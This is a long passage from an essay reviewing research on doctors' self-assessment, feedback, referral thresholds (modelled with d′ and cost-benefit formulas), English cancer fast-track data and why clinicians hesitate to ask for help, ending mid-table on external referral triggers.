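The scores are only roughly comparable. Helm's scores ignore ties, which makes them slightly too high. The other scores pool everyone's answers, so they partly reflect differences between people. The figures in the first column are even rougher, because for Friedman's participants and the Turkish participants they count "confident" as 100% and "not confident" as 0%.

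Even so, the sign of the first column changes from study to study, while the second stays modest throughout. Whether doctors appear over- or underconfident seems to depend a good deal on how hard the cases are and how the question is asked. Meyer's internists looked very overconfident on cases that almost nobody solved, while the Turkish residents looked underconfident on questions that most of them could answer. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes people in general as somewhat overconfident but able to recognise their errors. Among doctors, overconfidence varies with the test, and the ability to recognise errors is limited.

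### Why practice gives so little feedback

People usually get better at judging how likely they are to be right if they find out whether they were. Weather forecasters learn by the next evening whether it rained, but a general practitioner mostly sees whether the patient comes back, which is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis was correct.

In clinical work, doctors tend to take the absence of feedback as a sign that they were right, according to Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*. In an invented example, a doctor makes 100 diagnoses and 15 are wrong. Nine of those 15 patients recover anyway, because most minor illnesses pass whatever the diagnosis. Four lose patience and go to someone else, who doesn't write to the first doctor. Two return, still ill. The doctor has seen two mistakes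 in 100 and may reasonably believe that he is right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 85%. *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* attributes doctors' overconfidence partly to human nature and partly to the system they work in.

Referral skews the feedback a doctor gets on his diagnoses. When a specialist writes back, the general practitioner finds out what was wrong with a patient he had doubts about. He gets no letter about the patients he felt sure of, because he didn't refer them. Over the years he may learn quite well whether his doubts are justified, but still have little idea how often he is right when he feels certain.

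### What happens when doctors do get feedback

Staal, Katarya and colleagues tested whether providing the missing feedback would help. They asked 125 Dutch medical students who were about to start clinical internships to diagnose 20 chest X-rays, each showing one of four abnormalities or none. One group got no feedback, a second learned after each X-ray whether they had been right, and a third also saw the correct diagnosis and an explanation. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

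| | No feedback | Right or wrong only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new X-rays | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence (out of 10) | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| R² between interns' confidence and accuracy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Feedback made the interns better at reading X-rays. The researchers acknowledge that it is less clear whether it also made them better at judging their own accuracy. Average confidence rose by about 6 points out of 100 and accuracy by 16 to 19, so the gap between the two closed mainly because the interns read X-rays more accurately. The rise in R² means that confident interns were somewhat more often the accurate ones. It doesn't show that individual interns got better at identifying which X-rays they had misread, which is the ability that matters for referral.

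The gain appeared only on the easier X-rays, where R² was 0.06 without feedback and 0.22 with explanations. On the difficult ones, it was between 0.01 and 0.02 in all three groups. However, only two of the ten test X-rays were difficult, so an intern could only score 0, 50 or 100% on them, and a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

Some independent evidence supports this result. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) tested feedback on harder cases, after an earlier experiment had found that it improved doctors' calibration on easy ones. The study randomly assigned 69 general-practice residents to diagnose cases with or without feedback, and according to Staal and colleagues, calibration did not improve. If that holds up, feedback helps least with the patients for whom doctors most need to recognise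 their limits. One possible reason is that the lessons of a difficult case apply to fewer other cases. Learning that they misread one rare illness does little to help doctors notice a different one.

Doctors can also use video to check themselves, though mostly on skills and not diagnoses. Of the nine studies in *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians*, five found that people judged their performance more accurately after watching a recording of themselves, of an expert, or of a range of performances. In one of those five, trainee surgeons who watched their own mock oral examinations became more accurate only on certain items, such as organisation and decision-making. In another trial, emergency medicine residents who watched a video of themselves and heard an instructor's comments were no more accurate than those who only heard the comments.

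The nine studies had 240 participants, six of whom were fully qualified physicians. Eight used simulations, pigs or mock examinations. In the one that used real operations, nine surgical residents watched video of their own work a week or more later, and the study found no change. Video may well be useful in training, but there is little evidence so far that it helps the independent doctor who decides whether to refer.

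Medical educators often advise doctors to stop and think again about a diagnosis. In an experiment at teaching hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario, 47 residents quickly diagnosed 16 written cases, with about 20 minutes for the whole set. The researchers then asked them to reconsider their diagnoses carefully and change any they wished. Unlike most tests of reflection, this one let the residents decide which diagnoses to revisit and how. Half could reread the full case, while the other half saw only the patient's main complaint and a photograph.

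The residents changed 60 of their 745 diagnoses, or 8%, although more than half of the 745 had been wrong or only partly right. They tended to change the weaker ones, as the diagnoses they changed had first averaged 0.64 out of 2, compared with 1.25 for those they kept. But they kept more than four-fifths of the completely wrong diagnoses, and the completely wrong ones they changed still averaged only 0.5 afterwards. The number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322, and the average score from 1.20 to 1.22.

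The researchers concluded that knowledge matters more than reflection, which seems fair for getting the diagnosis right. It is less clear what the result means for referral. A resident who doubted a diagnosis but could think of nothing better had no reason to change it, whereas a doctor with a real patient could ask someone who might know. The residents probably doubted more diagnoses than the 60 they changed. In Staal's experiment, internal medicine residents were asked whether they wanted more resources, and they said yes for most of the cases they had got wrong and most of those they had got right.

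## How doubt becomes a referral

A doctor who notices a doubt still has to decide whether it is large enough to act on. Nearly every diagnosis leaves some doubt, and a general practitioner who referred patients at the slightest uncertainty would refer almost everyone. So each doctor has a threshold, usually unspoken, for how much doubt justifies a referral.

Burton, McLernon and Lee (2017), in *Distinguishing variation in referral accuracy from referral threshold*, treat the decision to refer as a kind of diagnostic test. Its sensitivity is the share of patients needing a specialist whom the doctor refers, and its specificity is the share of all other patients whom the doctor does not refer. A doctor who lowers the threshold for referral refers more patients of both kinds, which raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. To improve both at once, the doctor has to get better at telling which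 patients need a specialist.

### A worked example

Suppose a general practitioner sees 1,000 patients. She can manage 900 of them, and the other 100 are beyond her competence. Her doubt about the manageable cases follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her doubt about the hard cases follows a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean. The distance between the means, which psychologists call d′ ("d prime"), measures her discrimination. At a d′ of 0 the hard cases cause her no more doubt than the rest, and at 4 the two curves barely overlap.

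She refers everyone whose doubt exceeds her threshold, t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

share of manageable cases referred = 1 − Φ(t)

share of hard cases referred = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

She refers 10% of the manageable cases when t is 1.28. At that threshold, she catches 22 of the 100 hard cases if her d′ is a weak 0.5, and 76 if it is a strong 2. The last two rows of the table show the results if she lowers her threshold until she catches 80.

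| Discrimination | Threshold | Hard cases referred (of 100) | Manageable cases referred (of 900) | Share of referrals that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (d′ = 0.5) | 1.28 | 22 | 90 | 19% |
| Strong (d′ = 2) | 1.28 | 76 | 90 | 46% |
| Weak (d′ = 0.5) | −0.34 | 80 | 570 | 12% |
| Strong (d′ = 2) | 1.16 | 80 | 111 | 42% |

A campaign to make doctors more cautious might move the weak discriminator from the first row to the third. She would miss 20 hard cases instead of 78 but make 480 more needless referrals, and she would be no better at telling hard cases from the rest. She would need more knowledge, a better test or some other source of information to improve at that.

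Where the threshold should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the chance that a patient needs a specialist, B the benefit of referring a patient who does, and C the cost of referring one who doesn't. Referral is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends urgent referral when the risk of cancer is above 3%. By this formula, a 3% threshold makes sense if the benefit of one timely cancer referral outweighs the drawbacks of about 32 needless ones.

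Even the best threshold can't make up for weak discrimination. Suppose that missing one hard case does as much harm as nine needless referrals. Referring everybody and referring nobody then each cause 900 units of harm. Each using her best possible threshold, the weak discriminator reduces the harm to about 720 units and the strong one to about 290.

Doctors' doubt probably doesn't follow two bell curves so neatly. No workable threshold would lead to a referral in a case like Mrs King's, because her doctor felt hardly any doubt.

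### Cancer referrals from English practices

General practitioners in England can refer a patient with possible cancer through a fast track, in which a specialist should see them within two weeks. Burton and colleagues used national figures for 2010 to 2014 from 5,479 practices, covering 46 million patients and just over a million new cancers. They counted a cancer as caught if the patient came through the fast track, and as missed if the patient came by an ordinary referral or as an emergency.

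Nobody records how many patients had worrying symptoms but neither cancer nor a referral, so Burton and colleagues had to estimate this number. Earlier studies suggested that 1% to 5% of people who see a general practitioner with a possible cancer symptom turn out to have cancer. The researchers assumed 3%, or about 33 patients with symptoms for every case of cancer.

On that assumption, the practices caught 47.4% of cancers and kept 87.8% of the patients without cancer off the fast track. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, between the values for the two doctors in the example. But the figure depends heavily on the assumption, and would be about 0.75 if the true share were 5% and 1.7 if it were 1%.

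About 37% of practices had a referral threshold that differed from the norm by more than chance would explain, and 22% differed in how accurately they chose patients to refer. Practices with many older patients tended to choose more accurately, perhaps because their doctors see more cancer. The method may account for some of this pattern, because the researchers assumed a 3% chance of cancer for every practice, although the same symptom is more likely to mean cancer in an older person.

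Burton and colleagues also calculated that if all practices behaved like the fifth of practices with the highest referral rates, the share of cancers caught by the fast track would rise by 3.3 percentage points, to 50.6%, and urgent referrals would rise by 36.9%. In their model, practices make between nine and ten urgent referrals for each cancer caught, but each additional cancer would take about 51 more referrals.

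This calculation may overstate how many extra referrals are needed to find one more cancer. It compares different practices rather than the same practices before and after a change, and the practices that referred most also tended to choose patients less accurately. In the highest-referring fifth, 193 practices had unusually low accuracy, compared with 58 in the lowest-referring fifth. A practice that chose patients well and lowered only its referral threshold might find more cancers per extra referral. But a lower threshold would not catch patients who go to an emergency department without first seeing a general practitioner.

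### Doctors judging the same patients

National figures describe practices, which have different patients, so researchers have to give individual doctors the same cases to compare them fairly. In *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018) showed 216 English general practitioners short descriptions of 44 patients who might have lung cancer. Half of the patients had a high enough estimated risk to justify urgent referral under the national guidance. The researchers therefore tested whether doctors agreed with a risk-based guideline, not whether they could tell who had cancer.

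The doctors urgently referred 46% of the patients who qualified and 23% of those who didn't. Their average d′ was 0.77. With that d′, the general practitioner in the worked example would catch 30 hard cases if she referred 10% of the 900 manageable ones. To catch 80 hard cases, she would have to refer about 475 of the manageable ones.

Kostopoulou, Nurek and Delaney (2020), in *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, repeated the experiment with 252 general practitioners and 48 patients who might have bowel cancer. The doctors referred 74% of the patients who qualified and 46% of those who didn't. Friedman's faculty internists would have sought help at the same rates for their wrong and right diagnoses, respectively. Average d′ was 0.79, almost the same as for lung cancer, but the doctors needed much less evidence before they referred. The researchers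 suggest that doctors may consider bowel cancer more common or more treatable.

Among the 165 doctors who took part in both experiments, those with a low threshold for referring one cancer tended to have a low threshold for the other (correlation 0.39). Their discrimination scores for the two cancers were not correlated (0.01), which Kostopoulou and colleagues take as a sign that knowledge of symptoms is specific to each cancer.

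That may be right, but the scores are too noisy to show it. Each doctor judged only 22 to 24 patients of each kind. Even if all the doctors had discriminated equally well, chance alone could have given their scores a standard deviation of nearly 0.4. The actual standard deviation was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.32 in the second. The experiments therefore give little evidence on whether some doctors are better than others at choosing whom to refer. They do give good evidence that doctors differ in how readily they refer, because the differences in threshold were far too large to be chance.

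English health authorities publish a common measure of quality, the proportion of each practice's urgent referrals that turn out to be cancer. Both experiments suggest that a high proportion may not reflect good judgement, because doctors from practices with high proportions were more reluctant to refer than other doctors but no better at discriminating. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a national study of 1.4 million cancer patients that found higher mortality where this proportion was higher. Reluctance to refer is one possible explanation.

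Doctors in the lung cancer experiment also gave a working diagnosis, which gives some idea of why they missed patients. Three of the five patients they missed most often were short of breath. In these misses, doctors suggested a chronic lung disease 75% of the time and mentioned cancer as a possibility only 11% of the time. The other two patients had lost their appetite. The most common response in their case, given in 35% of misses, was that the doctor was too uncertain to name a diagnosis. A lower threshold for referral would probably help the patients with no appetite, because their doctors already had doubts. It would do less for the breathless patients, whose doctors had found an explanation that seemed to fit.

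A doctor's threshold for referral seems to depend partly on values. A doctor who knows that a patient's risk of cancer is 5% still has to decide whether that is high enough to refer. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, asked 200 general practitioners to judge nine patients with possible bowel cancer, then showed them a computer's estimate of each patient's risk and let them revise their answers. The doctors left 75% of their referral decisions unchanged. They were more inclined to refer if they believed referral greatly benefits patients, or if they thought missing a cancer was much worse than referring too many people. Seeing the estimated risk did not significantly weaken the influence of these values.

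### Why some doctors refer more than others

By 1989, published studies had found 20-fold differences in the rates at which general practitioners referred patients to hospital clinics. Moore and Roland (1989), in *How much variation in referral rates among general practitioners*, used a simple model to show that chance could explain a significant part of this variation, since most studies had counted fairly few referrals.

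In *Examining the variation in GPs' referral practice*, Ringberg, Fleten and Førde (2014) reported that patients' age, sex and illnesses account for less than 40% of the variation, and the known characteristics of doctors and practices for less than 10%. Doctors are easier to compare fairly in out-of-hours services, because those on the same rota see patients from the same population. In one such service in Oxfordshire, the share of patients that each general practitioner referred to hospital ranged from 1% to 21%.

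In Bristol, two social scientists interviewed 15 general practitioners who had worked for the same out-of-hours service, five each with high, medium and low rates of referral to hospital. The interviewers didn't know who was in which group until afterwards. All 15 attached similar importance to the patient's clinical condition, but the low referrers talked confidently about their experience and didn't worry much after a shift. The high referrers tended to feel that they hadn't known or done enough, and thought that bad experiences had rightly made them more cautious. Some had faced complaints, which they said made them more likely to send patients to hospital.

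All the high and low referrers correctly guessed which group they were in, so these doctors had a fair idea of their own thresholds. The interviews, published in 2007, fit the idea that confidence keeps patients out of hospital. But they cannot show whether that confidence was justified, because nobody checked whether the low referrers were missing patients who needed admission or the high referrers were admitting patients needlessly. The low referrers were also older and all men. Doctors looking back may also describe their decisions as more reasoned than they were.

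Ringberg and colleagues avoided relying on doctors' memories by questioning them immediately. A questionnaire appeared on the screens of 44 general practitioners in northern Norway after each of about 100 consecutive consultations per doctor, 4,350 in total. In the 595 consultations that led to a referral, the doctors rated how well each of nine possible reasons applied.

The doctors considered 93% of the referrals medically necessary, and often gave other reasons as well. The patient had wanted the referral in 44% of cases, the doctor wanted to avoid overlooking anything in 27.5%, and the doctor admitted to not knowing enough about the problem in 21%. Fear of overlooking something was a reason for 32.7% of referrals by the quarter of doctors who referred most, and for 11.9% by the quarter who referred least. Because the first group also referred more often, they referred at least five patients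 in every 100 consultations partly for this reason, compared with about one at most for the second group.

Women gave lack of knowledge as a reason more often than men did (26% of referrals against 15%). They may have known less, been readier to admit a gap, or used a lower threshold for referral. In both of the English experiments that measured d′, women referred more readily than men and discriminated between cases about equally well. The Norwegian doctors explained only the referrals they made, so the study does not cover patients they had doubts about but did not refer.

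Many referrals have little to do with doubt. When 127 general practitioners around Oxford recorded 18,754 outpatient referrals, 35% were for a particular treatment or operation. A doctor who refers a patient for a hernia repair, for example, usually has no doubt about whether he could do it himself.

A high referral rate is not necessarily a sign of ignorance either. In *General practitioner outpatient referrals*, Reynolds, Chitnis and Roland studied 395 referrals from a group practice in suburban Birmingham and found that doctors with special expertise in eye problems or in ear, nose and throat problems had high referral rates to those specialties. Perhaps they recognised more conditions that a specialist could treat, or saw more patients with such conditions. The study covered only five partners and a trainee, too few to settle the matter, but it gives reason not to assume that confident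 experts refer less.

*Role of primary care physician factors on diagnostic testing and referral decisions* (Hardy, Yue and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 29 studies of how doctors' own characteristics affect the way they investigate possible cancer. Most consistently, doctors investigated when the symptoms alarmed them. In one study, the odds of a referral were about 2.6 times higher when the doctor suspected cancer or another serious disease. Doctors who thought of cancer at the start also had about twice the odds of recommending an appropriate investigation.

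The findings on experience and on attitudes to uncertainty were mixed. Fear of being sued made no difference in two quantitative studies, but doctors in interviews, such as those in Bristol, said complaints had changed how they practised. The interviews may have picked up something the surveys missed, or doctors may misjudge what drives their decisions.

### The case for tolerating uncertainty

In *General practitioners do not need to be certain* (*Australian Journal of General Practice*), Doust, MacIsaac and colleagues (2026) argue against the idea that doctors should doubt more so that they refer more. They point out that patients come to general practitioners without being screened first, and often at an early stage of illness. About 170 common conditions make up 85% of the problems they manage, but one consultation in ten involves one of thousands of rarer conditions. In a British study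 of patients with a new problem, a certain diagnosis was possible less than half the time. If general practitioners tried to rule out every possibility, they would need to test or refer most of these patients, and hospitals could not cope.

Doust and colleagues want doctors to practise safely even when they are uncertain. They recommend learning which diagnoses a doctor must not miss, being honest with patients about uncertainty, and "safety netting", which means explaining which symptoms should bring a patient back and arranging an early review when there is cause for concern. A doctor who thinks a man's shoulder is sore because he has taken up tennis might ask to see him again in a week, in case the pain has another cause.

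Early review gives the doctor a third option, since in the worked example she could only keep a patient or refer them. If a second visit gives her another impression, as informative as the first and independent of it, averaging the two multiplies her d′ by √2. The weak discriminator's d′ rises from 0.5 to 0.71, and she catches 28 hard cases instead of 22 without referring any more of the manageable ones. The gain could be larger if the illness has become easier to recognise by then. But there could be no gain if she interprets everything the patient tells her at the second visit in the light of her first diagnosis, as Flamm seems to have done with Mrs King.

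Another difficulty with the argument is that general practitioners see many cases but get little feedback. The Bristol doctors complained that they got no routine feedback after their shifts. Doust and colleagues trust the intuition of experienced doctors because it develops from seeing many cases and getting reliable feedback. Long experience without feedback may make doctors comfortable with uncertainty but no better at judging it.

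Needless referrals cause harm. Jiwa (2010), in *Referral from primary to secondary care*, notes that some patients may suffer from unnecessary investigation while others may miss timely access to experts who could help them. A patient referred for possible bowel cancer may have a colonoscopy, which is uncomfortable and invasive. The Bristol doctors mentioned hospital infections and said that older patients can lose independence on a ward. Needless referrals also take up appointments, so people who need a specialist wait longer.

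After NICE loosened its guidance on urgent cancer referrals in England in 2015, referrals rose substantially, as did the pressure on diagnostic services, according to *Cancer detection via primary care urgent referral and association with practice characteristics*. Over the longer term, the share of cancer patients diagnosed through the fast track has grown, and the share diagnosed as emergencies, who tend to do worse, has shrunk. Better access to tests and greater public awareness may have contributed, so this doesn't prove that a lower threshold saves lives. But it is a reason not to treat every referral that finds nothing as a mistake. At a 3% threshold, most urgent referrals will find no cancer even if every doctor follows the guidance perfectly.

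### Does poor self-assessment cause missed referrals?

It is plausible that doctors who overrate their competence feel less doubt, refer less and miss more patients who need a specialist, but very little research has tested this directly. Each step has some support. Self-ratings match outside measures weakly, the low referrers in Bristol sounded more confident, and the more confident internists in Meyer's study requested fewer tests. But these findings come from different doctors doing different things, so they don't show that the doctors who overrate themselves are the ones who miss referrals.

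Hardy and colleagues identified 11 characteristics of doctors that at least two studies had examined in connection with possible cancer, including age, sex, gut feeling and fear of being sued. Doctors' ratings of their own competence were not among them. Researchers have more often studied doctors' confidence in a particular diagnosis, mostly in experiments with written cases, where doctors lose no income or reputation by asking for help.

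A direct test would measure the same doctors' self-ratings and actual competence, then find out which of their patients should have seen a specialist and didn't. Researchers can count referrals fairly easily. To count missed ones, they would have to follow up the patients whom doctors didn't refer, including many who recovered or went elsewhere, and have someone judge each case without knowing the outcome. Jiwa wrote in 2010 that nobody knew how far patients suffer when a general practitioner doesn't refer them. Cancer is easier to study than most conditions because national registries eventually record nearly every case. But a late diagnosis may be due to the patient, the disease or a waiting list, and the registries don't record how sure the doctor felt.

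## Why doctors who know they need help may not ask for it

A late cancer diagnosis looks the same in a national registry whether the general practitioner never suspected cancer or suspected it and put off calling a specialist. The court cases include both kinds of failure. Flamm saw no need for help, while the doctor in *Jones v. Vroom* promised to arrange an eye specialist for his patient but never did.

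Suppose two general practitioners each see 100 patients whose problems are beyond the doctor's competence. The first notices 90 of these cases but dislikes asking for help, and asks for it in half of them. The second notices only 50 but asks for help with about nine in ten of those.

| Patients who get help, of 100 who need it | Reluctant doctor | Unaware doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 45 | 45 |
| If the doctor always asked when in doubt | 90 | 50 |
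| If the doctor noticed every hard case | 50 | 90 |

A hospital that counted referrals could not tell these doctors apart, and if it gave them both the same remedy, it would waste most of its effort on one of them. Training in self-awareness would do little for the reluctant doctor, who already knows. An encouraging specialist at the end of the phone would do little for the unaware one. (The last row is probably too hopeful, since newly noticed doubts would tend to be fainter, and the doctor might act on fewer of them.)

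### What trainees consider before they call

Asking for help is easiest to study in trainees, because answering their questions is part of their supervisors' job. Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) studied how trainees decide whether to ask, and reported their findings in *It's a Cultural Expectation* and a companion *BMJ* article, *Preserving Professional Credibility*. They spent 216 hours watching teams on internal medicine wards and in emergency departments at three Canadian teaching hospitals, and briefly interviewed 65 of the 88 people they had watched. They then held 36 longer interviews, using video scenes to draw out influences that people might not mention unprompted.

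When deciding whether to ask for help, trainees thought first about the patient, considering how important the question was and whether the decision was theirs to make. They also considered whether the supervisor was available and approachable, how skilled they were, how much they wanted independence, and who was evaluating them. They believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would make them seem less credible.

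So the residents prepared reasons why a question mattered, worked out a plan before calling, saved questions for a good moment, and chose carefully whom to ask. Some of this is harmless or even useful, since a trainee who has to propose a plan will learn more than one who just asks what to do. Saving questions is riskier because the patient has to wait. Some residents take their questions to nurses or fellow trainees, which protects their standing with the supervisor but may get them a worse answer.

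Kennedy and colleagues concluded that trainees felt pressure to work alone partly because they saw doctors as a group of independent high achievers. Heavy workloads and constant evaluation added to the pressure. One of their suggestions is that supervisors involve trainees when asking a colleague for help, so that trainees see that independent doctors also ask for help.

Interviews like these can show what people were thinking but not how often a patient went without help as a result. Surveys give a rough idea of how common the hesitation is. Just over 50,000 British trainees completed the General Medical Council's *National training survey 2025* (2025), which asked for the first time about reluctance to escalate a patient, meaning to bring the case to a supervising clinician. Overall, 21% had felt apprehensive or hesitant about it at least once in the past 12 months (GMC, 2025), rising to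 27% in obstetrics and gynaecology and 29% in surgery. About 10% hesitated weekly or monthly, according to healthandcare.scot's *Too many doctors hesitant to ask for help*. The share who never hesitated was 79% again the following year, as NHS Employers' *GMC publishes results 2026 national training survey* (2026) reports.

Many of the 21% who hesitated presumably called in the end. But a trainee who hesitates has already noticed that something may be wrong, so the 21% suggest a problem at the last step of a referral, when the doctor has to make the call. The other 79% are harder to interpret, because they include trainees who call readily and perhaps some who rarely think they need to.

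Supervisors can make the problem better or worse. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on how trainees learn at work, concludes that trainees ask for help more readily when the supervisor is approachable and has made clear when to call. They ask less when the supervisor is intolerant, mentions being busy, or has complained about earlier calls. The review adds that this discouragement may matter only when the need for help isn't clear-cut. If so, it would be less of a concern in emergencies than in cases like Mrs King's, where the need for a specialist was never so obvious that her doctor had to call one.

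General practice trainees often need help while the patient is in the room, so they may worry about the patient's opinion as well as the supervisor's. In the trainee survey reported in *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training*, 19% thought that asking for help lowered patients' opinion of their competence, 25% thought it raised it, and 57% saw no difference. Trainees who had worked at the practice for less than six months, who may most need to ask, were more likely to fear that asking would lower patients' opinion of them.

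Another survey of family-practice trainees, however, found little sign that personal discomfort or concern for appearances influenced whether they sought help during a consultation, perhaps because they put the patient's safety first. The trainees may also not have wanted to admit that such worries affected them. Or the results may differ because asking for help is harder in the Canadian hospitals, with their large teams and frequent evaluations, than in a small practice.

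### Surgeons calling a colleague

In *The call, the save, and the threat*, Novick, Lingard and Cristancho (2015) found that surgeons' reluctance to ask for help doesn't end with training, even though nobody is grading them any more. They interviewed 14 fully qualified surgeons from several specialties, at three hospital sites in Canada, about asking another surgeon for help when an operation became complex or took an unexpected turn.

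The surgeons asked for help when they wanted technical assistance or advice on decisions. They also had reasons they were less open about, including moral support, "saving face" and "political cover". Help brought extra skill, a broader view of the operation and emotional support, and the surgeons often learned something. They weighed these benefits against the risk of losing control of the operation, looking less competent, and failing to develop their own judgement and skill.

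Concern for reputation may stop a surgeon from calling for help, because calling looks weak, or lead him to call, because a bad result looks worse if he faced it alone. Which concern is stronger presumably depends on how the other surgeons in the department talk about such calls. *Three faces of the surgeon*, a Moulton Lab study of how surgeons manage the impression they make, drew on interviews and observations. It found that surgeons were expected to project an image of competence in front of their surgical colleagues, who are the people a surgeon in difficulty would have to call.

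A sample of fourteen surgeons at one academic centre can't show how common any of this is. The method also over-represents failures where the surgeon wondered whether to call for help, because surgeons can't describe the times when it never occurred to them. Studies of "slowing down" in surgery have much the same limitation.

### Unsure people who do not ask, even in private

Experiments can measure both how confident people are and whether they ask for help. Fraundorf and colleagues conclude that people are generally more likely to seek help when they are less confident, but sometimes don't seek it even then. They suggest that asking for help takes time and exposes people to others' judgement, and that these drawbacks may be especially great for people from disadvantaged groups, who may fear confirming a stereotype.

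In one online experiment, 212 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as how many keys a piano has, and rated their confidence in each answer. Some could then submit the answer or ask for help, while others could submit it or reply "I don't know". A right answer earned two pence and a wrong one lost two. Saying "I don't know" was free. Help cost a penny and consisted of an answer from an earlier participant who, according to the researchers, had been more accurate than 80% of the others.

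A correct answer earned two pence and a wrong one lost two, so someone with probability p of being right could expect to earn 4p − 2 pence by answering. Saying "I don't know" earned nothing, so it was better than answering only when p was below 50%. Help from a fully trustworthy source earned two pence minus its one-penny cost, so it was better than answering alone whenever p was below 75%. People with access to help should therefore have used it more often than the others said "I don't know", but they used it less often, and their requests were less closely related to their confidence.

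The participants may have had good reasons not to ask for help. A helper who beat 80% of other people at a quiz isn't necessarily right 80% of the time, and asking for help is better than answering "I don't know" only if the helper is right more than 75% of the time. Asking also meant coming back to the question later. Still, the penalty was a penny and no colleague was watching, so it seems that people who doubt their answers may not ask for help even without a hospital hierarchy.

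Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, found something somewhat different. How often people gave up on questions varied with the task and the incentives, but their confidence when they gave up stayed about the same, whether the option was "don't know", "skip" or "help". If that is right, people have a fairly stable confidence threshold for asking a computer for help, and what varies in hospitals is mostly the downside of asking a particular person.

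Fear of exposure is harder to show in a laboratory. In *High Impostors Are More Hesitant to Ask for Help*, Chen and Son (2024) gave 144 students at an American women's college four hard puzzles and a button that revealed how to solve each one. They expected students who often felt like frauds to press it less. On the mathematical puzzles, these students asked slightly less and waited slightly longer, but Chen and Son call this only a "slight indication", a weaker claim than their title. But the students were alone with a computer, so perhaps they had little fear of exposure.

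### How money and distance change the threshold

The earlier threshold for p, the chance that a patient needs a specialist, was C / (B + C), which weighed only the benefit of a needed referral (B) and the cost of a needless one (C). Now suppose that asking also costs the doctor something, k, in the same units. If he gives his own cost the same weight, he will refer only when

p > (C + k) / (B + C)

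With B at 32 and C at 1, the threshold is 3%, as in the English guidance on cancer. If referring burdens the doctor as much as three needless referrals burden patients, the threshold rises to 12%. Without being aware of any calculation, he may feel that a patient's 5% or 10% risk doesn't justify the phone call.

The way a doctor is paid can raise or lower k. A doctor paid a fee for each visit or procedure loses income when the patient goes elsewhere, which makes k positive. A doctor paid a fixed yearly sum for each patient loses no income by referring and saves some work, so k may be negative and he may refer patients he could have treated. These predictions assume that the doctor responds to the incentives, which is against the professional codes.

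A shortage of specialists is different because much of the burden falls on the patient. If a long wait or journey halves the benefit of referral, from 32 to 16, the threshold for referring rises from 3% to about 6%, even for a doctor who considers only the patient's interests. A rural doctor may therefore be right to refer less often than a city doctor who has the same doubts. Written advice sent electronically by a specialist would help in both situations, because the patient avoids the journey and the general practitioner keeps the case.

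### Making it easier to ask

Having help available can change how people judge their own answers. In one problem-solving experiment, participants who could get help needed more confidence before they accepted their own answer, even when they didn't use the help. A doctor who can easily reach a colleague might likewise be less willing to settle for a doubtful diagnosis.

Four Harvard teaching hospitals learned from their malpractice insurer, CRICO, that communication had failed in 70% of surgery-related malpractice cases. According to CRICO's *Surgery Algorithm*, attending surgeons often didn't know that a patient's condition had changed, and residents who should have phoned them delayed or decided against it. The chiefs of surgery therefore gave surgical residents a card listing the events that required a call, day or night.

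MDedge's *Explicit guidelines improve resident attending communication* lists reasons for a resident to contact the attending surgeon. These include significant neurological changes, major wound complications, unplanned blood transfusions, invasive procedures, and medication or treatment errors that need correcting. The list also includes a request from a nurse or another doctor to contact the surgeon, and the resident's own concern.

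A resident who phones a surgeon at three in the morning about a transfusion may seem unable to cope. With the card, the resident is following instructions and doesn't need to build a case or wait for a good moment. CRICO's *A Policy-Based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns* (2011) compared the hospitals before and after the policy and reports that potentially harmful communication breakdowns fell significantly. Other changes at the same hospitals could explain the drop, and fewer breakdowns don't necessarily mean fewer injured patients. Still, the study measured a change in what doctors did, which most research on help-seeking doesn't do.

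Allowing residents to call about any concern helps only those who have a concern. A friendlier or cheaper specialist would probably have made no difference to Flamm.

Another surgical team made consultation routine instead of waiting for a surgeon to want it. According to Notable Grand Rounds (2025), a surgical lecture series, the team recorded 872 consultations during operations in the first half of 2008. In 81% of them, a more experienced surgeon reviewed the operation at a point fixed in advance, such as just before the operating surgeon clipped any structures in a gallbladder removal. The other 19% followed a complication, an unexpected finding or a need to depart from the usual approach. These changed the plan 63% of the time, while the routine ones did so less than 5% of the time. The surgeons classified the consultations themselves afterwards, so the exact figures are uncertain.

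## Referral rules that do not wait for the doctor's doubt

The surgeons who had a colleague review operations at fixed points were using an external trigger, meaning a rule, measurement or other person that starts a referral or review whether or not the practitioner has doubts. Their routine reviews rarely changed the plan, and most external triggers are cruder than a good doctor's judgement. But external triggers can still identify patients whom that judgement misses, because the two tend to fail in different cases.

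When referral depends on a doctor's own doubt, the ignorance that leads him to misdiagnose an embolism can also keep him from doubting the diagnosis. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a machine and its backup, as when two pumps share a power supply. Other prompts for referral, such as a checklist, a thermometer reading or a worried daughter, can also be wrong, but usually for other reasons.

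How much a trigger adds depends on this difference. The weak discriminator in the earlier example referred 22 of 100 hard cases. Suppose a rule would catch 60 of the 100 by itself. The number that both the doctor and the rule miss is

missed = 100 − 22 − 60 + (cases that both catch)

| How the rule's 60 cases relate to the doctor's 22 | Both catch | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| The rule catches none of the doctor's 22 | 0 | 18 |
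| The two are independent, so the rule catches 60% of the doctor's 22 and 60% of the rest | 13 | 31 |
| The rule catches all of the doctor's 22 | 22 | 40 |

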